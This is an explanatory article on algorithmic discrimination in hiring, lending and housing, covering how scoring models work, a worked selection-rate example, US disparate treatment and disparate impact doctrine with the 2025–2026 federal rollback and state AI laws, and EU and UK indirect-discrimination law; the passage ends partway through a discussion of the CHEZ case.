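# Algorithmic discrimination: its definition in law, its technical causes and its remedies

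## What is algorithmic discrimination?

Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified disadvantage that results from an automated score, ranking or decision and is linked to a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Lawyers call these protected characteristics because the law forbids or limits unequal treatment based on them. Employers use automated systems to screen job applications, lenders to decide on credit, landlords to vet tenants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

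The systems range from crude to highly complex. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US legal actions over real systems. In one, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accused the company iTutor of using recruiting software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such an age limit requires no machine learning. Derek Mobley's case against the software firm Workday is harder to assess. Swisher (2026) recounts in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, sometimes by email at two in the morning. Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, alleges that the software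 filtered out applicants like him. Testing such a claim requires knowing how a scoring model is built.

### How a scoring model works

Most of these systems estimate something that the decision-maker cannot yet observe. An employer wants to know how well an applicant will perform, but the applicant has never worked there, so the employer looks at people it hired before. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, compare the data to a spreadsheet with one row per past worker. Some columns hold features, the facts available at the time of application, such as education or work history. The quantity the model is meant to predict is called the target variable, and another column holds each worker's recorded value of it, called the label.

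Somebody has to choose that target, because a manager may want "good workers" but a training procedure needs a recorded value for each worker. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department where some past officers made many arrests and others built good relations with residents. If the department picks arrests as its target, it will fill up with people who resemble the officers who made many arrests. In lending, the target is often "creditworthiness", which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, describe as a construct that lenders needed for their own purposes rather than an inborn property of borrowers.

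Training searches for the formula that most closely reproduces the labels from the features. In the simplest version, least squares, the procedure squares the difference between score and label for every past worker, adds up the squares and keeps the formula with the smallest total. Developers decide which features to offer, and correlations in the data determine how much weight each one gets. For example, if left-handed officers did as well as right-handed ones, handedness will get no weight. Kleinberg and colleagues call the procedure the "trainer" and the resulting formula the "screener". Developers test the screener on a hold-out set, which consists of cases they kept out of training, because a formula can fit chance patterns in its training examples and predict poorly for new people.

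A hold-out test will not reveal wrong labels, because the held-out cases get their labels from the same source as the training data. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made this point to the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*: if an employer has rated its disabled workers below their real performance, the computer treats those ratings as correct.

The screener returns a score for each new applicant. *Classification*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the person's features and Y = 1 means that the person has the outcome being predicted. Here, the ideal score is the share of people with features x who turn out to be qualified. Real scores only approximate this share, because no employer has seen enough people with every combination of features.

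An employer can turn scores into decisions by selecting applicants above a threshold, which depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let r be an applicant's score, read as the probability that the applicant is qualified. If hiring an unqualified person costs the employer c₁ and rejecting a qualified one costs c₂, selecting the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − r) × c₁, and rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of r × c₂. Selection therefore has the lower expected cost when r is above c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). This threshold is one half if the two costs are equal, and three quarters if hiring an unqualified person costs three times as much as rejecting a qualified one. The employer sets these costs, and the applicants harmed by mistakes have no say in them.

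Scholars differ on how far people control the result. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that once developers have chosen the outcome, the candidate features and the training data, the screener follows more or less mechanically, so discrimination enters through those choices. Swisher stresses that no human designs the categories into which a model sorts people. The two descriptions are compatible. Developers' choices determine the screener, but Kleinberg and colleagues also say that nobody can tell what it will do without running it. A developer can therefore cause a disadvantage that nobody foresaw, and an investigator with access to the data and the model can still trace its source.

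### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for the same job, and the employer selects applicants using a model's scores. In group A, 500 people are qualified, and the employer selects 500, of whom 400 are qualified. In group B, 200 people are qualified, and the employer selects 200, of whom 160 are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
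| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Selected | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

"Positive" means that the model gave the favourable answer, and "true" or "false" means that the answer was right or wrong. Of the 500 people selected from group A, 400 are true positives and 100 are false positives. The group has 500 qualified members, so the model rejected 100 of them, and these are the false negatives. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified, which is 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

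The table requires knowing who is qualified, but an employer learns this only about the people it hires, and only through whatever measure of performance it keeps.

### Error, disparity and discrimination

The word "bias" has at least three meanings, and arguments about algorithms often go wrong because the speakers are using different ones. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) finds that even the research literature uses "bias", "fairness" and "discrimination" interchangeably.

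Statisticians call an estimate biased when its average differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the hypothetical example of Amazon predicting every delivery a few hours too early. This bias would affect all customers equally, so it would not be discrimination in the legal sense. Estimates can also be unbiased in the statistical sense even when many individual predictions are wrong. The hiring model misjudges 200 people in group A and 80 in group B, but in each group the employer selects exactly as many people as are qualified, so the totals are unbiased.

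A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups. The employer selects half of group A and a fifth of group B. Better prediction would not close this gap, because a model that made no mistakes would still select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. Whether the gap is unlawful depends largely on its cause and on whether the employer can justify it. Kleinberg and colleagues say that a disparity in hiring is not enough to show that anyone discriminated. Grazioso and colleagues take the same view of European law, but add that a disparity may be enough to make the employer prove that it treated people equally.

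Not all disparities matter in the same way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a 2016 investigation of the neighbourhoods in which Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, a Black resident's chance of living in an eligible area was less than half that of a White resident. Amazon said that it had based its decisions on efficiency and cost, and that race was not a factor. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. The racial gap drew attention because it matched long-standing patterns of segregation.

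Part of a gap between groups can come from the model's errors. If the employer had selected only 120 people from group B, the gap would have grown from 300 to 380, and the additional 80 would be due to the model's underestimate of that group. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) proposes a legal target for decision-makers of minimising the disparity that comes from estimation error. It cautions that forcing equal rates where groups truly differ, as age groups do in financial services, could harm the group that the law protects. The proposal depends on measuring the "true" difference accurately. If the count of qualified people relies on biased performance reviews, some of the 300 is error as well, and the table cannot show it.

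Barocas and Selbst made a related distinction in 2015 between models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". A model that is not good enough misjudges members of a group, perhaps because the training data included few of them. A model that is too good predicts accurately, but because the qualities employers look for are unevenly distributed in society, its predictions reproduce that unevenness. More data may correct the inaccurate model, but it won't remove the disparities that the accurate model reproduces. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, expect that disparities may even increase as models become more accurate, to the extent that the models pick up inequalities that correlate with race and predict the outcome.

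Unlawful discrimination can happen without any statistical error. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) sets out two motives for discrimination that economists distinguish. In taste-based discrimination, the decision-maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker uses a protected characteristic to predict something else. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that correctly believes that women, on average, leave the workforce more often than men, but cannot tell which women will leave, so it rates all women lower. The policy may be profitable, but it is generally unlawful in the United States, and it penalises women who had no intention of leaving.

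Discrimination can also occur without a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white candidates as a group had scored higher than Black candidates on a promotion test for firefighters in New Haven. The city, which said it feared liability for the gap, threw out the results and promoted nobody, so there was no racial disparity in promotions. The US Supreme Court nonetheless held that the city had unlawfully discriminated, because it had acted on account of race.

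### Two aims that pull apart

The central disagreement in *Ricci* is about what discrimination law is for. One view, anticlassification, is that decision-makers should not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, whatever the purpose. The other, antisubordination, is that the law should break down hierarchies in which some groups are persistently worse off, even if that means taking group membership into account. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trace the debate to the legal scholar Owen Fiss in 1976. Anticlassification protects majorities as well as minorities, and Xiang and Raji (2019) point out in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that white men brought many of the landmark American cases, against policies meant to benefit minorities.

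Anticlassification and antisubordination both oppose open prejudice. A sign reading "no women need apply" classifies people by sex and also subordinates women. The two aims can diverge with scoring models, because a model can disadvantage a group without using any information that names it. Suppose the employer in the example deletes every record of who is in group A or group B. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", and Xiang and Raji identify it as a form of anticlassification. The selections may well stay at 500 and 200, because the other features can carry the same information. An advocate of antisubordination would ask why so few people in group B are qualified, and whether the employer should keep passing that disadvantage on.

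To narrow the gap deliberately, the employer has to look at group membership at some point, if only to measure the result. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer that tests its screening model, finds that it favours white applicants, and retrains it or switches to a model with a smaller gap. A responsible employer should do this on an antisubordination view, but they warn that a court following the reasoning of *Ricci* could treat it as racial discrimination. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, see the same threat to the whole field of algorithmic fairness, whose methods mostly weigh predictions according to protected characteristics. The legal scholar Pauline Kim disagrees, and argued in 2022 that an employer can consider race when correcting a model without classifying anyone by race.

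The conflict is sometimes between merit and equality. Group B has only 200 qualified members, so an employer that insisted on selecting 500 people from each group would have to take at least 300 unqualified people from group B. But the conflict also arises where group information would make the predictions better. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college that relies on teachers' letters, when the teachers have undervalued students of one race. Those students go on to earn better grades than their letters suggested. Only a model with access to race can detect this pattern and correct for it. A strict rule against classification would leave the teachers' prejudice in place and make the forecasts less accurate.

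American courts have been moving towards anticlassification for decades. In 2026, Banks and colleagues report, a majority of the Supreme Court referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time. The older idea survives in part in the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral rule may be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The two aims compete even within this doctrine. According to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, one can read it as a way to expose well-hidden intent or as an attempt to reduce inequalities that past injustice produced. An employer whose model nobody designed to discriminate faces much greater legal risk under the second reading than under the first.

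## When does US law count an automated decision as discrimination?

Congress has prohibited discrimination field by field, in employment, housing, credit and elsewhere, and each law applies whether a manager or a program makes the decision. The United States has no general law against algorithmic discrimination. A person challenging a decision can allege disparate treatment, meaning that the decision-maker treated them worse because of a protected characteristic. Some of the laws also allow a claim of disparate impact, which traditionally requires no proof of intent. Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to abolish disparate impact claims or confine them to cases of suspected intent. The outcome matters for automated decisions because a model can produce a large disparity that nobody intended.

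### Disparate treatment and intent

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers from refusing to hire people "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The simplest automated case is a program that takes one of these characteristics as an input and marks people down for it. The plaintiff does not have to prove hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer deducted larger pension contributions from women's pay than from men's, because women on average live longer. Although the average was correct, the Supreme Court found a violation, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man. The same reasoning rules out a hiring model that scores women lower because of their sex.

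The employer also can't escape liability by showing that the model weighed hundreds of other features. Under a 1991 amendment, an employer violates Title VII if a protected characteristic was one motivating factor in the decision, although the plaintiff recovers less if the employer would have made the same decision without it.

Intentional discrimination is much harder to prove when the developer has left race and sex out of the data, because the plaintiff must then show that somebody meant to disadvantage a protected group. Fitting a formula to past labels involves no intent, so the plaintiff must show that the intent came from the people who chose the target, the features or the threshold, or who kept the system running after they saw its results.

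Knowing that a policy will disadvantage a group is not enough to establish discriminatory intent. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans a preference for state jobs. The legislature knew that nearly all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law because discriminatory purpose requires choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, and the legislature had acted only "in spite of" that effect. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have also applied its definition of intent to civil rights statutes.

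The Court made a related distinction about proxies, features that carry information about a protected characteristic. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have gained his pension rights, which depended on years of service. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Court held that this alone does not make a decision based on years of service a decision based on age. The Court added that the case would be different if the employer assumed that longer-serving workers were older and acted on that assumption.

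On this reasoning, an employer commits disparate treatment if it feeds postcodes into a model to keep Black applicants out, but probably not if it uses them because they improve the predictions, even if it knows that they also track race. Federal credit rules now contain a similar distinction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) makes a neutral criterion unlawful only if it works as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming a protected group. The rule therefore does not cover proxies that a training procedure finds by itself.

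It is less clear how the law should treat an employer that keeps using a model after learning from an audit how it uses postcodes. The employer's knowledge is evidence of intent but not conclusive, and a plaintiff would look for more evidence in the history of the decision or in departures from the employer's usual procedures. Barocas and Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a prejudiced employer could also use a model to hide deliberate discrimination, which they called masking. The law already forbids masking, but the plaintiff has to prove that it occurred.

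### Disparate impact, step by step

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had previously reserved for white workers. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII, because Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

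In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, most of the cannery workers at an Alaska salmon company were nonwhite, and most of the better jobs went to white workers. The Court held that the plaintiffs could not rely on that imbalance alone and had to identify the practice that caused it. It also held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, while the plaintiffs kept the burden of persuading the court. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the second holding and wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII as three steps.

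First, the plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. In the earlier hypothetical example, the employer selected 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so group B's selection rate is 40% of group A's. If these are racial groups, that ratio is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 80%. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The plaintiff must also connect the gap to the model. Advertising the job in places where few members of group B would see it, for example, is a separate practice with its own effects.

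A scoring model may combine hundreds of features, and a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out which of them caused the gap between groups. The 1991 Act therefore lets a plaintiff treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer also cannot defend a biased screening stage by compensating for it at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test eliminated Black candidates for promotion at a disproportionate rate, and the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final totals were no defence to claims by the Black candidates who had failed the test.

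At the second step, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". Under the Uniform Guidelines, the employer should validate its selection procedure, for example with data showing that scores correlate with important elements of work behaviour.

An employer that succeeds can still lose at the third step if the plaintiff shows that there is a less discriminatory alternative and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Such an alternative is another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity. The word "refuses" is hard to apply when the alternative is a different model that nobody has built yet, since the employer may never have had the chance to turn it down.

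*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) extended disparate impact to housing by five votes to four. A civil rights group had complained that Texas directed too many tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black city neighbourhoods and too few to white suburbs. The Court accepted the theory but limited it. Plaintiffs had to meet a "robust causality requirement", and defendants had to be allowed to explain the valid interest their policies served. The majority warned that without these limits, defendants might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued. Both sides in the present dispute rely on this decision.

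### Which laws allow the claim

To decide whether a particular statute covers disparate impact, the Supreme Court looks mainly for words about the effects of an action. Title VII and the age discrimination law forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The Fair Housing Act forbids a landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

| Field | Statute | Does it cover disparate impact? |
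|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Title VII | Yes, under *Griggs* and the 1991 Act |
| Employment: age 40 and over | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), with a wider defence |
| Disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes for employment and businesses open to the public; appeals courts point in different directions on public services |
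| Housing, including home loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed; the Supreme Court has never decided |
| Programmes with federal funding | Title VI | No; the statute reaches only intentional discrimination |

Even where US law counts an automated decision as discrimination, it protects some groups less than others. An employer can defend a practice that harms older workers by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age law's disparate-impact provision protects existing employees but not outside applicants, which would exclude most people whom a hiring model rejects. Disability law is more generous in one respect, because it covers selection criteria that screen out an individual with a disability, so a plaintiff may not need statistics about a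 group. If a video interview tool gave an applicant a low score because of a speech impairment, the employer would have to justify the criterion even if no other disabled person had applied.

### Is accurate prediction a sufficient defence?

Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that the business necessity step may offer little protection against a machine-learning model. If the target is relevant to the job, as sales figures or length of service may be, a model that predicts it well is job-related almost by definition. In the hypothetical example, 80% of the people selected from each group are qualified, a much larger share than among all applicants. The employer could justify the model with this figure, and a court might accept that even though the gap in selection rates remains.

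Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that an employer should not be able to defend a model by showing a correlation alone, because finding correlations is what such models are built to do. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and to defend the quality of the data and the way developers built the model. Kim relies on a part of Title VII that forbids employers to "classify" workers in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. Kim is asking courts to go further than they usually have in applying the doctrine.

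*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) supports part of Kim's position. An employer had tried to validate its tests by comparing workers' scores with rankings from their supervisors. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because the supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell what they were judging. A model trained on such rankings has the same weakness, however accurately it reproduces them.

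Barocas and Selbst's argument is strongest when the model accurately predicts a sound target, because the plaintiff then has no grounds for a challenge under *Albemarle*. That leaves the third step, where the plaintiff may be able to point to an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. The law's protection therefore depends on how strictly courts apply the last two steps, both of which the federal government proposed to relax in 2026.

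### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's central objection, as quoted by the Justice Department, is that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. Although an executive order cannot repeal a statute, it can direct the agencies that enforce it. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using the doctrine in their civil rights enforcement.

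In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the parts of its Title VI rules that prohibited unintentional disparate impact in federally funded programmes. This left a large gap because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce such rules. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations, but this would not undo *Inclusive Communities*, which rests on the Fair Housing Act itself.

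Credit law changed the most. Since 1977 the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised an "effects test", the credit regulators' name for disparate impact. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal to delete the test, most of them opposed, and finalised the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test.

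The Bureau argues mainly from the Act's text, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics and contains nothing like "otherwise adversely affect". Opponents replied that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau answered that the provision could simply distinguish degrees of intent. The legislative history also supported the opponents. When Congress expanded the Act in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau gave this little weight because a committee report is not part of the statute.

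The Bureau's position is harder to reconcile with *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court also applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans and similar transactions. That section forbids businesses to "discriminate" and does not mention effects. The Bureau distinguishes it by pointing to neighbouring provisions, especially an exemption for property appraisers that would have no purpose if the law reached only intentional discrimination. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained its decision so briefly that it is hard to know how much the exemption mattered. Lower courts have given little guidance on credit. Two federal appeals courts have found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two more have assumed it without deciding.

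Several commenters warned that the change would matter most for automated credit models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The Bureau replied that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and make it harder to use models to expand access to credit, and that in any case Congress had made the choice.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the community group Rise Economy and two firms that analyse models for disparities, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on 27 May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case was pending, so it took effect on 21 July. The court's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts an appeal whichever side wins, and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

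### The Justice Department's reading of Title VII

Employment was harder for the administration because Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII. The Justice Department responded on 9 June 2026 with an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the provision is constitutional only as a tool to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, but does not call for the courts to strike it down.

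The opinion therefore reinterprets all three steps. In its reading, plaintiffs must show, from their first court filing onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity. Employers need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. Finally, plaintiffs must prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking its costs into account, and the employer wins if cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

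Even a modestly accurate hiring model would pass the second step, so Barocas and Selbst's prediction would come true for nearly every system on the market. Plaintiffs would often lose at the third step too, because small differences in accuracy or cost between two models are open to reasonable debate. The doctrine would also be no help against models whose developers had no hidden prejudice, because revealing such prejudice would be its only purpose.

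The Office of Legal Counsel also declared the validation requirements in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. It counted 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines call essential for a study comparing scores with job performance, and argued that such demands push employers to make race-based decisions because that is a cheaper way to avoid liability. The opinion does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification.

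A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has covered more than motive since 1964, when Congress prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that the established doctrine drives employers to make decisions based on race. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems for unjustified barriers. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the EEOC, had raised a similar concern about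 AI hiring tools when the agency announced its enforcement priorities.

The former officials have the better case on the text and history of Title VII. The Court decided *Griggs* on the basis that the employer had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that there was a serious risk of intent, noting that Duke Power introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk. The presumption that tests are job-related is also difficult to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress required the employer to prove that they are. Even in *Wards Cove*, which Congress partly overturned for being too favourable to employers, the Court said that an insubstantial justification was not enough.

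The constitutional argument is a more serious threat to the doctrine. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, although Congress had amended the section to cover discriminatory results. The former officials reply that *Callais* concerned drawing electoral districts by race, which is very different from choosing an employment test. That is true, but the decision shows that the present Court is willing to read an intent requirement into a law about effects. The Court has not yet decided whether to do the same to Title VII.

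### What remains in force

The opinion does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises employers, tells its clients that the statute and existing case law still control, and that they should keep checking whether their selection criteria are job-related. The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. The EEOC's 30 June vote to rescind two documents on voluntary affirmative action did not affect the Guidelines.

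Workers must file a complaint with the EEOC before they sue under Title VII, but they can go to court even if the agency declines to act. Derek Mobley's case against Workday is a private suit. Private plaintiffs have lost the help of an agency that can investigate an employer's system at public expense, and few rejected applicants can pay for such an investigation themselves.

Borrowers are in a weaker position. They can still argue in court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and judges owe no deference to the Bureau's view. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A lender could use this defence for decisions made while the 2026 rule was in force. Title VII has a similar defence, but it covers the EEOC's written opinions, not the Justice Department's. Mortgage applicants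 can avoid the problem by suing under the Fair Housing Act, but applicants for credit cards and car loans cannot.

### State definitions

State laws differ most sharply on whether discrimination requires intent. In Texas, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act.

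Illinois took the opposite approach on the same day. Its amended Human Rights Act forbids employers to use AI that has "the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also forbids them to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected class. The Act names no other proxies, so those fall under the general rule.

New Jersey and California rely on their existing discrimination laws. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights announced in January 2025 that the state's Law Against Discrimination covers automated tools, even if the organisation using the tool did not intend to discriminate and bought it from someone else. The Division adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply both disparate treatment and disparate impact to automated decision systems. They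 define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, so a feature can count as a proxy even if nobody chose it for that purpose. They also allow courts to consider whether the employer tested its system for bias.

Connecticut's 2022 data privacy act requires companies to assess the risks of profiling consumers if the profiling creates a reasonably foreseeable risk of "unlawful disparate impact", but whether an impact is unlawful depends on other laws. Colorado's 2024 AI law had its own definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differential treatment or impact, but the state later repealed the duty that depended on it.

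The intent requirement in Texas's AI law does not fully protect employers, because the state's older employment law, chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code, still contains a disparate-impact provision modelled on the federal one. A rejected applicant who cannot prove intent may therefore have a good case under the Labor Code even without one under the AI law.

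## When does European law count an automated decision as discrimination?

European law does not require proof of intent to discriminate for either direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, or indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. A decision-maker can often justify indirect discrimination but rarely direct discrimination, so the outcome of a case about a biased model may depend on which of the two it is.

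### The definitions

Under the EU's equality directives, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another, real or hypothetical, in a comparable situation "on grounds of" a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the decision-maker cannot objectively justify it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with *Kalliri* (2017), in which the Greek police required recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The Court of Justice of the EU treated the rule as indirect discrimination because it excluded far more women than men but did not refer to sex.

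Using a scoring model can count as a practice in the same way, as Kelly-Lyth (2023) explains in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*. The Court has never set a figure for how large the disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men but only 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for unfair dismissal. The Court thought this gap did not appear large enough, but said a smaller gap might count if it persisted for years. The gap in the hypothetical hiring example, 50% against 20%, is far larger.

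The UK's Equality Act 2010 has nearly the same definitions, because British and EU law developed together before Brexit. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. Nobody could explain the gap, and the Court held that the claimants did not have to, which helps anyone challenging a model whose workings are obscure. Since 2024, people who lack the protected characteristic but suffer the same disadvantage from the practice have also been able to bring a claim under the Act.

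The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states, prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the other rights it grants. People can bring claims only against a state, though a state may be liable for failing to protect them from a company. Under the European Court of Human Rights' test, unequal treatment is unlawful if it has no "objective and reasonable justification" (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*). The court applies this test to both direct and indirect discrimination, but demands very weighty reasons for distinctions based on race or sex.

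The EU directives apply to private companies through national law, but their coverage is uneven.

| Characteristic | Employment | Goods and services | General education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes, except media content and advertising | No |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No |

A lender whose model lowers the scores of disabled borrowers does not breach these directives, but it may well breach national law, because the directives only set a minimum and many countries go further.

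### The justification test

To justify a practice that has put a protected group at a disadvantage, a company must prove that the practice serves a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving that aim, is necessary, and strikes an acceptable balance between the company's needs and the harm to the group. Under Title VII, by contrast, the plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

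A legitimate aim is usually the easiest part of the justification to show. Saving money is unlikely to be enough by itself, but Kelly-Lyth cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that the prediction task, such as identifying good workers, will often supply one. A court could still reject a target like "culture fit" on the ground that it merely preserves an unequal workforce.

Scholars disagree about whether a model's accuracy is enough to prove its suitability. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that favours applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. It is accurate in the sense that the people it scores highly are promoted quickly. But if the managers who promote them prefer men, the model is predicting that preference. Hacker thinks that an employer need only show that the model predicts well, without explaining why each feature matters. Kelly-Lyth replies that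 courts should demand such an explanation and that nothing in the legislation prevents them from doing so.

The choice of features can also affect suitability. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* gives the example of postcodes: an insurer has good reason to use them when pricing flood cover, because they carry information about terrain and past flooding, but a university has no comparable reason to use them when judging applicants' merit.

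*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) shows how the Court of Justice approaches necessity and balance. In a mostly Roma district, an electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high for residents to read easily. Elsewhere it mounted them at 1.70 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. The Court accepted these aims as legitimate but told the Bulgarian court to examine whether less restrictive means could have achieved them. The Bulgarian equality commission had pointed out that other distributors had returned their meters to a normal height and used other methods to prevent tampering. Even if it found no less restrictive means, the Bulgarian court had to weigh the company's interest against the residents' interest in monitoring their electricity use and against the stigma of a measure that treated a whole district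 as suspects.

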